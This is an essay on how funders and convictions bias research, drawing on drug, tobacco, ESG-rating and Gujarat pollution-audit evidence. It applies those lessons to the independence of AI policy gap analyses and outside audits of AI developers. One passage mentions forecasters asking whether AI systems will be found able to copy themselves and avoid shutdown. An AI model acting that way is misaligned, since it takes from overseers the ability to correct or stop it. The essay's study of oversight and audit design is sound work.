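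A small collection of gap analyses could reveal a very large sponsor effect but would probably miss one of the size found in drug studies. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 76% at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 130 studies in each group. Fewer than ten in each group would probably be enough to detect a difference as large as the one among the passive smoking reviews.

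### Steering the question

A sponsor's choice of what to study is the closest medical parallel to a commissioner's choice of scope. Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney reviewed 36 studies of corporate influence on research agendas, according to Medical Xpress' *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Nineteen showed that industry tends to favour questions about products and activities it can sell. Seven used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and ten asked researchers about their experience.

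Food companies, for example, tend to fund research on single nutrients rather than whole diets. A manufacturer can add a vitamin to a breakfast cereal and advertise it, but can't easily profit from people cooking more vegetables. Research funded by the gambling industry tends to focus on the psychology or genes of addicts, which draws attention away from the design of the games.

Five tobacco companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to the National Academies, the center's peer-reviewed projects studied topics such as carpet fumes and whether a pot plant improves the air in an office. None focused on passive smoking. The center funded research on passive smoking through a smaller set of projects without peer review, which the companies used in court. A scientist who studied carpets for the center could have done excellent work and still helped shift the literature on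 indoor air toward topics other than cigarettes.

*The Science for Profit Model*, an account of how corporations influence science, describes research that may be sound but is "safe" for the sponsor because of its focus. An AI company that makes no image generators could fund a rigorous analysis of gaps in the law on deepfakes at little risk to itself. A philanthropist with better motives could skew the literature in a similar way. If a foundation pays for ten sound studies of loss of control over AI and nobody pays for one on job loss, a reader who counts studies will get a lopsided picture of which gaps are serious.

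The evidence that sponsors influence research agendas is less settled than the evidence that they influence results. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some researchers have found no significant commercial distortion of academic agendas. It also criticises the common method of asking scientists about this influence, because they may not notice what has affected their choice of topic. In the studies that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed, scientists who accepted industry money tended to view industry's role more favourably than those who did not.

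Limited disclosure also weakens the evidence. When the Sydney group examined research funded by food companies, only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars gave enough detail to analyse. The high share of exercise research in the group's survey is therefore based on only two unusually open sponsors.

### Commitment without a sponsor, and a sponsor without commitment

Researchers who believe in a treatment tend to get better results from it even when nobody pays them to, which psychologists call the allegiance effect. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* drew on 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials and compared trials by researchers who favoured one therapy with the other trials. The favoured therapy's odds ratio was 1.31 times as large in the trials by researchers who favoured it. If neutral researchers found that a therapy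 multiplied the odds of recovery by 1.5, researchers who favoured it would find that it roughly doubled them.

The estimate is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 1.03, which is almost no effect, to 1.66, and the effect was not significant for cognitive behavioural therapy. Its size also can't be compared with the 1.27 for drug companies, because it measures how large the reported benefits are, while the drug company figure measures how often they appear.

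Part of the effect may come from the choice of comparison, as in drug trials. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* examined studies that compared humanistic therapy, a family of approaches built on empathy and the patient's own insight, with other kinds. Many of the researchers favoured the rival therapy, and many of the humanistic treatments they tested were not full versions of what humanistic therapists offer. The paper attributes allegiance to a tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not to deliberate skewing of results. Researchers may also deliver their preferred therapy better, or may have come to prefer it because it works.

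The psychotherapy trials suggest that conviction alone can be associated with different results, which complicates Bero's position. She told the National Academies workshop that she regards an emphasis on nonfinancial interests as a red flag for industry involvement. She also said there was no evidence that being a vegetarian influences nutrition research more than money does, and she may be right about that.

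*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* tested people who didn't choose which side they worked for. Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two standard risk assessment tools, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those on the prosecution side tended to score the offenders as more dangerous. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so roughly 80% of the prosecution's experts scored an offender higher than the average defence expert did.

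This is stronger evidence of influence than a comparison of published studies, because lawyers could not pick experts who already agreed with them. The researchers paid both groups, so payment alone can't explain the difference. Some experts' scores shifted simply because they believed they worked for one side, even though they used a fixed scale. Coding a law as 2 or 3 out of 3 leaves at least as much room for judgement, so a coder who knows that a campaign group or trade association commissioned the study might be swayed in the same way.

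The immigration experiment with 71 teams remains weaker evidence on the effect of researchers' convictions. Borjas and Breznau still dispute the criticism of it, replying in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the critics have presented no new evidence that would change their conclusions. But even in their original analysis, the opposing teams' average estimates were close, at 0.014 and −0.019, and the difference became large only after they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines.

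### Why ratings of companies disagree

Investors can buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which assess how well companies treat the environment, their workers and society, and how well they are run. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies, mainly for 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

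Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agencies consider different topics | One includes lobbying and another doesn't | 38% |
| Measurement | They assess the same topic differently | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
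| Weight | They give the same topic different importance | Labour practices count for more in one rating | 6% |

An invented example with two AI scorecards shows how the split works. Each score is how many points a company is above or below the industry average, and each weight is a topic's share of the total.

| Topic | Scorecard A: score × weight | Scorecard B: score × weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 × 0.3 = 0 |
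| Whistleblower protection | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Openness | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | Not included |
| Existential safety | Not included | −2 × 0.4 = −0.8 |
| Total | 1.7 | −0.5 |

The scorecards differ by 2.2 points. Openness and existential safety each appear on only one scorecard, so scope accounts for 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2 points. To find the effect of measurement, we give both scorecards the same weight on each topic they share, using the average of their own weights. Safety testing then has a weight of 0.4, so the two-point difference in its scores accounts for 0.8 points. The whistleblower scores are the same, so that topic adds nothing. The remaining 0.2 points come from A's greater weight on safety testing. Scope therefore explains 55% of the difference, measurement 36% and weight 9%.

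Berg and colleagues did this for all the companies at once and estimated the weights statistically, since they did not know the agencies' exact formulas. The shares depend somewhat on the method. With another way of splitting the disagreement, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weight still mattered little. The shares also vary between agencies. Scope explained 81% of the disagreement between two ratings that belonged to the same provider and probably used similar data.

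The agencies' general impressions of a company affected their scores too. A company that scored well with an agency in one category was more likely to score well with the same agency in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores after Berg and colleagues controlled for company and category.

Investors, not the rated companies, pay for these ratings, so a company can't shop around for a flattering agency as it might with a credit rating. The agencies still disagree widely, so disagreement among AI scorecards or gap analyses is poor evidence of a sponsor effect by itself.

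### Splitting the disagreement between AI studies

The AI Safety Index's grades and weights are public, so it would be fairly easy to compare with another scorecard that also published its own. Nine companies are enough to work out the split one company at a time, as in the example, but too few to estimate unknown weights for dozens of categories, which Berg and colleagues did with 924 companies.

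An analyst applying this to gap analyses would compare risks instead of companies. Scope would cover both the catalogue of risks and the corpus of documents, and measurement would be the rule for coding those documents. Many gap analyses count every risk equally, so differences in weight don't arise among them, but they can still disagree about the threshold for calling a risk a gap.

Suppose one study reports eight gaps and another reports five, with three in common, so that seven are in dispute. An analyst could first set aside the risks that only one catalogue includes, say three. Searching the same documents might settle one of the remaining four, using the same coding rule might settle two more, and using the same threshold might settle the last. Differences in scope would then account for four of the seven disputes, differences in measurement for two, and the difference in threshold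 for one.

The order of these steps can affect the result. If a gap closes only when the analyst both adds labour law and counts mentions instead of duties, the change made last will seem to have closed it. A careful analyst would try several orders and report the range of results.

Differences in scope would probably explain more of the disagreement between AI studies than between ESG ratings. The six rating agencies share a core of topics that includes energy, product safety and labour practices, while the two reviews of AI companies' research had much less in common. If scope did explain much of the disagreement, that would be a reason to look at who chose the catalogue and the documents, but we still wouldn't know why they chose them.

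### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A tobacco company loses sales if people believe its product is deadly, so the tobacco evidence applies best to AI companies that would have to obey a new law and to firms that sell audits or compliance software, which also have money at stake. It applies less well to philanthropists, such as a foundation that fears loss of control, because they sell nothing whose price depends on the finding. Their influence may look more like allegiance. The evidence also applies less well to advocacy groups, which have convictions but also need donations. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* applies the lessons of the drug, tobacco and soft drink industries to social media companies, but those companies also have products to protect.

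Drug trials are also unusually easy to compare. Most declare their funding, and those in one field are often alike enough to pool, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. Researchers can count deaths or heart attacks in one trial and count them again in a later one, but they have no similar event to count when judging whether a law "covers" manipulation by chatbots. Berg (2025), in a later summary also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because they too lack a single measurable outcome, unlike credit ratings. Without such an outcome for gap analyses, a researcher could show that sponsored and independent ones differ, but not which group is closer to the truth.

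It is also hard to tell which gap analyses are independent. The Cochrane comparison works because governments and charities that don't sell drugs also pay for trials. In AI policy, governments are deciding whether to regulate, foundations promote causes, and universities depend on both for grants. Researchers could compare analyses from sponsors with opposite interests, such as trade associations and campaign groups, but if the findings differed, either or both sets could be biased.

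Most of the statistical evidence does not show whether funders change researchers' findings or choose researchers who already agree with them. The forensic experiment separates the two, but only for scores on a fixed scale. Holman and Bruner describe how, in the history of heart drugs, choosing the researchers was enough to mislead a whole field.

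## What makes a gap analysis credibly independent

Like the drug companies that chose sympathetic researchers, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could choose the auditors who measured their pollution. An experiment there gives the best evidence of what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the factories most likely to pollute to file a yearly audit with the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false readings could lose its certificate. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around $800 to carry out,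 and factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to randomly split 473 plants into two groups. One kept the old audit system for two years and the other got a new one.

| | Old system | New system |
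|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat fee of about $900 in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineers from independent colleges, who re-measured a random fifth without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, about $1,050 an audit for the most accurate half of auditors and $700 for the least accurate quarter |

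Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke. When the engineers re-measured, only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

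Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so an honest report was riskiest for those plants.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Higher pay without any checks would probably have done little, since auditors could have taken the money without changing their reports. The researchers put the cost of the new system at around $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years, and over a longer period the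 engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

### Applying the results to gap analyses

A ministry or foundation could pay for a gap analysis through a pool and let an outside body choose the author at random from a list of qualified teams. This would prevent the commissioner from picking a sincere researcher whose preferred taxonomy happens to suit it. Much would depend on who compiled the list, because a random draw from teams with the same outlook gives the same result as choosing one of them.

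Repeat checks are the easiest part to copy. A second team could score a random fifth of the documents without seeing the first team's scores. For the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied, that would be 137 documents, or about 68 hours of work at half an hour each. If the first team had skewed its scores on ten documents, the sample would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one of them.

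Accuracy bonuses are harder to copy because a second reader's score is only another opinion. A coder who earns more by agreeing with that reader may learn to make the same mistakes. A flat fee is simpler, provided it is high enough to pay for the time it takes to read the documents.

The changes in Gujarat did not affect the list of pollutants, which the regulations had already fixed. An auditor could report every reading truthfully and never mention a harmful pollutant that wasn't on the list. Such omissions are the bigger danger for a gap analysis, because a commissioner has more influence over which items are assessed than over how each one is scored.

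### Rules for government auditors and medical reviewers

The US Government Accountability Office sets rules for auditors of public programmes. The current version, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. It lists seven threats to an auditor's independence, and each has a likely counterpart in gap analyses.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in a gap analysis |
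|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor has a financial or other stake in the result | A firm that sells AI audits finds that the law requires too few |
| Self-review | The auditor judges its own earlier work | A team assesses whether its own risk catalogue is complete |
| Bias | The auditor's convictions affect its judgement | A campaigner against extreme risks scores how well laws cover them |
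| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | An agency relies on the industry groups it always consults |
| Undue influence | Outsiders put pressure on the auditor | Officials demand changes to a draft |
| Management participation | The auditor takes decisions that belong to the body under audit | A consultant writes a company's safety framework, then reviews it |
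| Structural | The auditor's place in government limits what it can report | A department reviews laws that its own minister defends |

The list of threats to independence includes convictions as well as money. GPO's *GAO Releases New Government Auditing Standards for 2024*, a summary from the US government's publisher, mentions political, ideological and social biases. By that standard, the AI Risk Repository's declaration of interests should have covered the co-author from a campaign group as well as the two from a testing company.

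Protection against structural threats has limits too. Australia's Productivity Commission is independent by statute, but the Treasurer still decides what to ask it.

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, goes further than disclosure. Its editors Tovey, Macbeth and colleagues (2018) call declaring a conflict of interest "essential but sometimes not sufficient" in *Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy*. Cochrane doesn't let companies with a financial interest in a review's outcome pay for it, and it bars their employees from writing it.

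The rules are looser for people with smaller conflicts, such as a doctor who has taken consultancy fees from a drug company. Under Cochrane's *Commercial sponsorship policy*, such a doctor could join a review if the lead author and more than half of the team had no conflicts. The stricter *Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) replaced this policy in October 2020 and raised the required share to two thirds. Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025) also covers the organisation's own groups, whose funding Cochrane checks every year.

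If AI researchers adopted these rules, no AI company could pay for an analysis of whether it needs more regulation. But the funding ban applies only to commercial organisations, so a foundation or campaign group could still fund such an analysis. Extending the ban to them would be difficult. Medicine has public funders with no product to sell, whereas in AI policy the obvious public funder is a government that may already have decided what it wants to do.

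### Outside checks on AI companies

Most recent proposals on independence in AI concern outside checks on AI developers. The evaluators who carry out these checks are in a similar position to the auditors in Gujarat, because the developer usually chooses them and negotiates the terms, often pays them, and can refuse them access next time.

Eight organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Their first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their pay must not depend on what they find. AEF-1 also covers the terms of access, such as how evaluators may use what they see.

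AVERI, another founding member, launched in January 2026 to promote audits of AI developers. Its head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask for more than AEF-1's minimum:

- On funding, lead auditors should own no shares in the company, audit firms should not depend heavily on one client, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on the other side.
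- On access, auditors should see confidential systems and records and interview staff, in a secure setting where the company can't watch the tests. If a company refuses access without good reason, they should assume the worst.
- On publication, the public should get a summary or an edited report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators get the full one. The company may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

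The limit on an auditor's dependence on any one client is hard to meet in such a small industry. Other professions often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If all its clients pay the same, a firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15% and eleven to keep each below 10%, but the AI Safety Index grades only nine companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, though presumably one below the 50% that Good Ancestors would accept from a single donor.

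They also doubt that rules of this kind are enough while developers choose their own auditors, and they asked for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay for audits. The money could come from insurers, regulators, businesses that use AI or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these yet, citing thin evidence, but call insurers "natural principals" because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Two co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company. The argument for insurers is a good one for harms that lead to claims, but an insurer has much less reason to pay for a study of concentrated power or lost jobs, since neither is likely to lead to a claim.

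Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* is closest to the Gujarat system. It proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No assessor would then depend on one company. But if the industry also decided who got the money, assessors would still have a reason to avoid upsetting it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sensibly treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems.

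AI companies want more discretion over outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use them "where appropriate" to supplement their own, which leaves each developer to decide when anyone else checks its work.

Written agreements could settle some of these questions in advance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests terms on access, confidential information and conflicts of interest, and warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine the evaluator's independence. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a company. Gujarat's three-year limit was a form of rotation, but more than a quarter of readings there were falsely reassuring, so rotation probably isn't enough by itself.

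These proposals are not independent of one another. At least 11 of the 26 people who wrote AEF-1 also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and several of them work for organisations that would get more work if audits became normal. The demanding standards they have set themselves count in their favour, but could also make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

The United Nations set lighter rules for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, so one government or company can't fill the panel. The members summarise existing research in a yearly report, which is meant to inform policy but not recommend it. They have no special access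 to companies' systems.

### Safeguards in the method

Safeguards in the method can show whether a finding depends on one convenient choice, which rules about people and money can't do. Each safeguard protects some of the points where a commissioner's aims can enter the analysis.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the catalogue | Scope, taxonomy | The result may not answer the commissioner's question |
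| The team registers a protocol before coding | Coding, publication | Less freedom to improve the method along the way |
| The team publishes its scores and data | Coding, wording of conclusions | Preparation time; some material is confidential |
| The team reports results under several taxonomies and thresholds | Taxonomy, coding | Longer reports with less quotable findings |
| Several teams analyse the same corpus | Taxonomy, coding | Several times the labour |
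| People who disagree do the study together | Scope, choice of experts, wording | Slow work that may stall |

A basic test of independence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) is who defines the harms, tasks and measures. The paper applies this test to joint government testing of AI agents, in which Kenya took part. Kenya was credited as a co-author, but the public record does not show that it had the right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools. Similarly, an outside expert can be named on the cover of a gap analysis without having any say over its list of risks.

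A commissioner could instead invite the public to nominate risks and leave the selection to a panel it doesn't appoint. It could also adopt a published catalogue, as Commonwealth Bank in effect did with MIT's, but if everyone adopts the same catalogue, every study will miss the risks it omits.

A team registers a protocol by publicly posting its catalogue, corpus, coding rule and threshold, with a date, before it scores anything. If the team later lowers the threshold because the first results were uninteresting, readers can see the change. A register also lets readers identify studies that were started but never published. It would have revealed the unpublished trials of the drug gabapentin before internal company documents did. With a register of government research, Sedley could have counted the studies that British departments had commissioned.

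Registration works less well when the documents are already public, because an analyst can have a language model score the whole corpus in an afternoon, see which rule gives the best headline, and register that rule the next day. Strict registration can also discourage real improvements, such as the MIT team's change from a five-point scale to a more reliable three-point one. The usual solution is to allow changes but report the results with and without them.

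Publishing the individual scores and data lets readers apply their own threshold or find errors. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends as much openness as possible so that others can repeat an evaluation where feasible. For analyses of laws, the main work is tidying the files. Publishing is harder for reviews of companies, because some evidence is confidential and a company that knows the exact test can prepare for it. MINT Lab describes one way around this, a testing arrangement in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, Google can't see the evaluator's questions.

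A gap analysis is more credibly independent if it reports results under several taxonomies and thresholds. In the invented example of ten AI policy documents, an analyst could count either mentions or duties, and could include or exclude general labour law, which gives four combinations. With the original thresholds, loss of control is a gap in all four, job loss and cyber misuse are gaps in two each, and bias and privacy are gaps in none. Reporting these counts gives readers much more information than only labelling a risk a gap.

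Three taxonomies, two sets of documents, two coding rules and three thresholds already make 36 combinations. Changing the threshold doesn't require rescoring, and a language model makes the other changes fairly easy to score, but someone still has to check the model's work under each taxonomy. An analyst could also fill the list with similar versions that all favour the same answer, so it helps if a critic proposes some of them.

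In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine didn't. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for other players, with a median of 1.31. Neither the analysts' earlier beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the differences between the estimates.

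If one team had done that study alone, readers would have seen one number and not known that other teams would get different ones. Readers of most gap analyses are probably in the same position. Few commissioners will pay for 29 teams, but even three would give some idea of how much a result depends on who did the coding. All the teams would still work from the same documents and question, so using more teams can't correct a commissioner's choice of either.

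A gap analysis can be more credibly independent when people who disagree work on it together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. The two sides agree on a method, and on what each result would mean, before they see any results. Good Ancestors and the Productivity Commission could have agreed on a list of cases, such as a chatbot that helps someone plan the release of a virus, and on what would count as the law dealing with each one. They would then probably have agreed on who, if anyone, the law requires to check the chatbot before its release, though they might still have disagreed about whether to pass an AI Act.

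Such work rarely gets the two sides to agree on the larger question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had 22 people who disagreed about AI's danger to humanity discuss it at length. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups had more success finding questions whose answers would change their minds, such as whether evaluators will discover by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

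The choice of opponents also affects what a study covers. Two sides that argue about extinction may both overlook job loss, and a study they both sign will still look balanced.

### Expertise and open advocacy

Strict independence can exclude the people who understand the subject. Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few qualified auditors. They would let these experts do specialised parts of an audit, provided the experts disclose their shares and someone without shares leads the audit. Because the leader could be in charge in name only while an expert with shares does the real work, they suggest that leaders sign the findings personally.

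Gap analyses can separate knowledge from judgement in a similar way. Regulators know their own laws, and companies know what their staff do, so both should be able to supply facts and correct mistakes, but they don't need to choose the catalogue of risks or the threshold. Australia's medicines regulator did both jobs when it reviewed its own legislation, but it could have contributed its expertise while someone else listed the risks. Expertise also matters less for coding published laws than for auditing confidential AI systems, since many lawyers with no stake in AI can read a statute.

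The other objection is that an open advocate may be more honest than an institution that claims to be neutral. Good Ancestors tells donors that it does research partly to gain credibility for its campaign, so readers can tell which way its findings are likely to lean. The Productivity Commission seems to prefer delaying new laws, but a reader who knows only that it is legally independent might not allow for that preference.

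When a group advocates openly, readers can infer the likely direction of its bias but not its size. Nobody outside Good Ancestors, for instance, knows how many of the experts in its survey were sympathisers. Openness helps most when readers can compare advocates from opposing sides. Advocates can also use every safeguard in the table, and a campaign group that registers its protocol and publishes its scores gives better evidence than a university that does neither.

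### Why disclosure doesn't fix the scope

Disclosing who funded a study helps readers assess the risks it covers. If they know that a foundation worried about loss of control paid for an analysis, they can examine its findings on loss of control more closely and perhaps try a different threshold. But if the analysis leaves job loss out of its catalogue of risks, disclosure doesn't give readers a score to adjust.

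A gap analysis's mandate can limit its findings. The UN panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so its reports would not identify a gap in the rules on autonomous weapons even if all 40 members disclosed all their interests and had no conflicts.

A more useful disclosure would list the risks and documents the team considered but left out, why each was left out, and who decided. This would take a page or two. A reader who saw "job loss: excluded at the ministry's request, separate study under way" would know to look for that study and could later ask whether it ever appeared.
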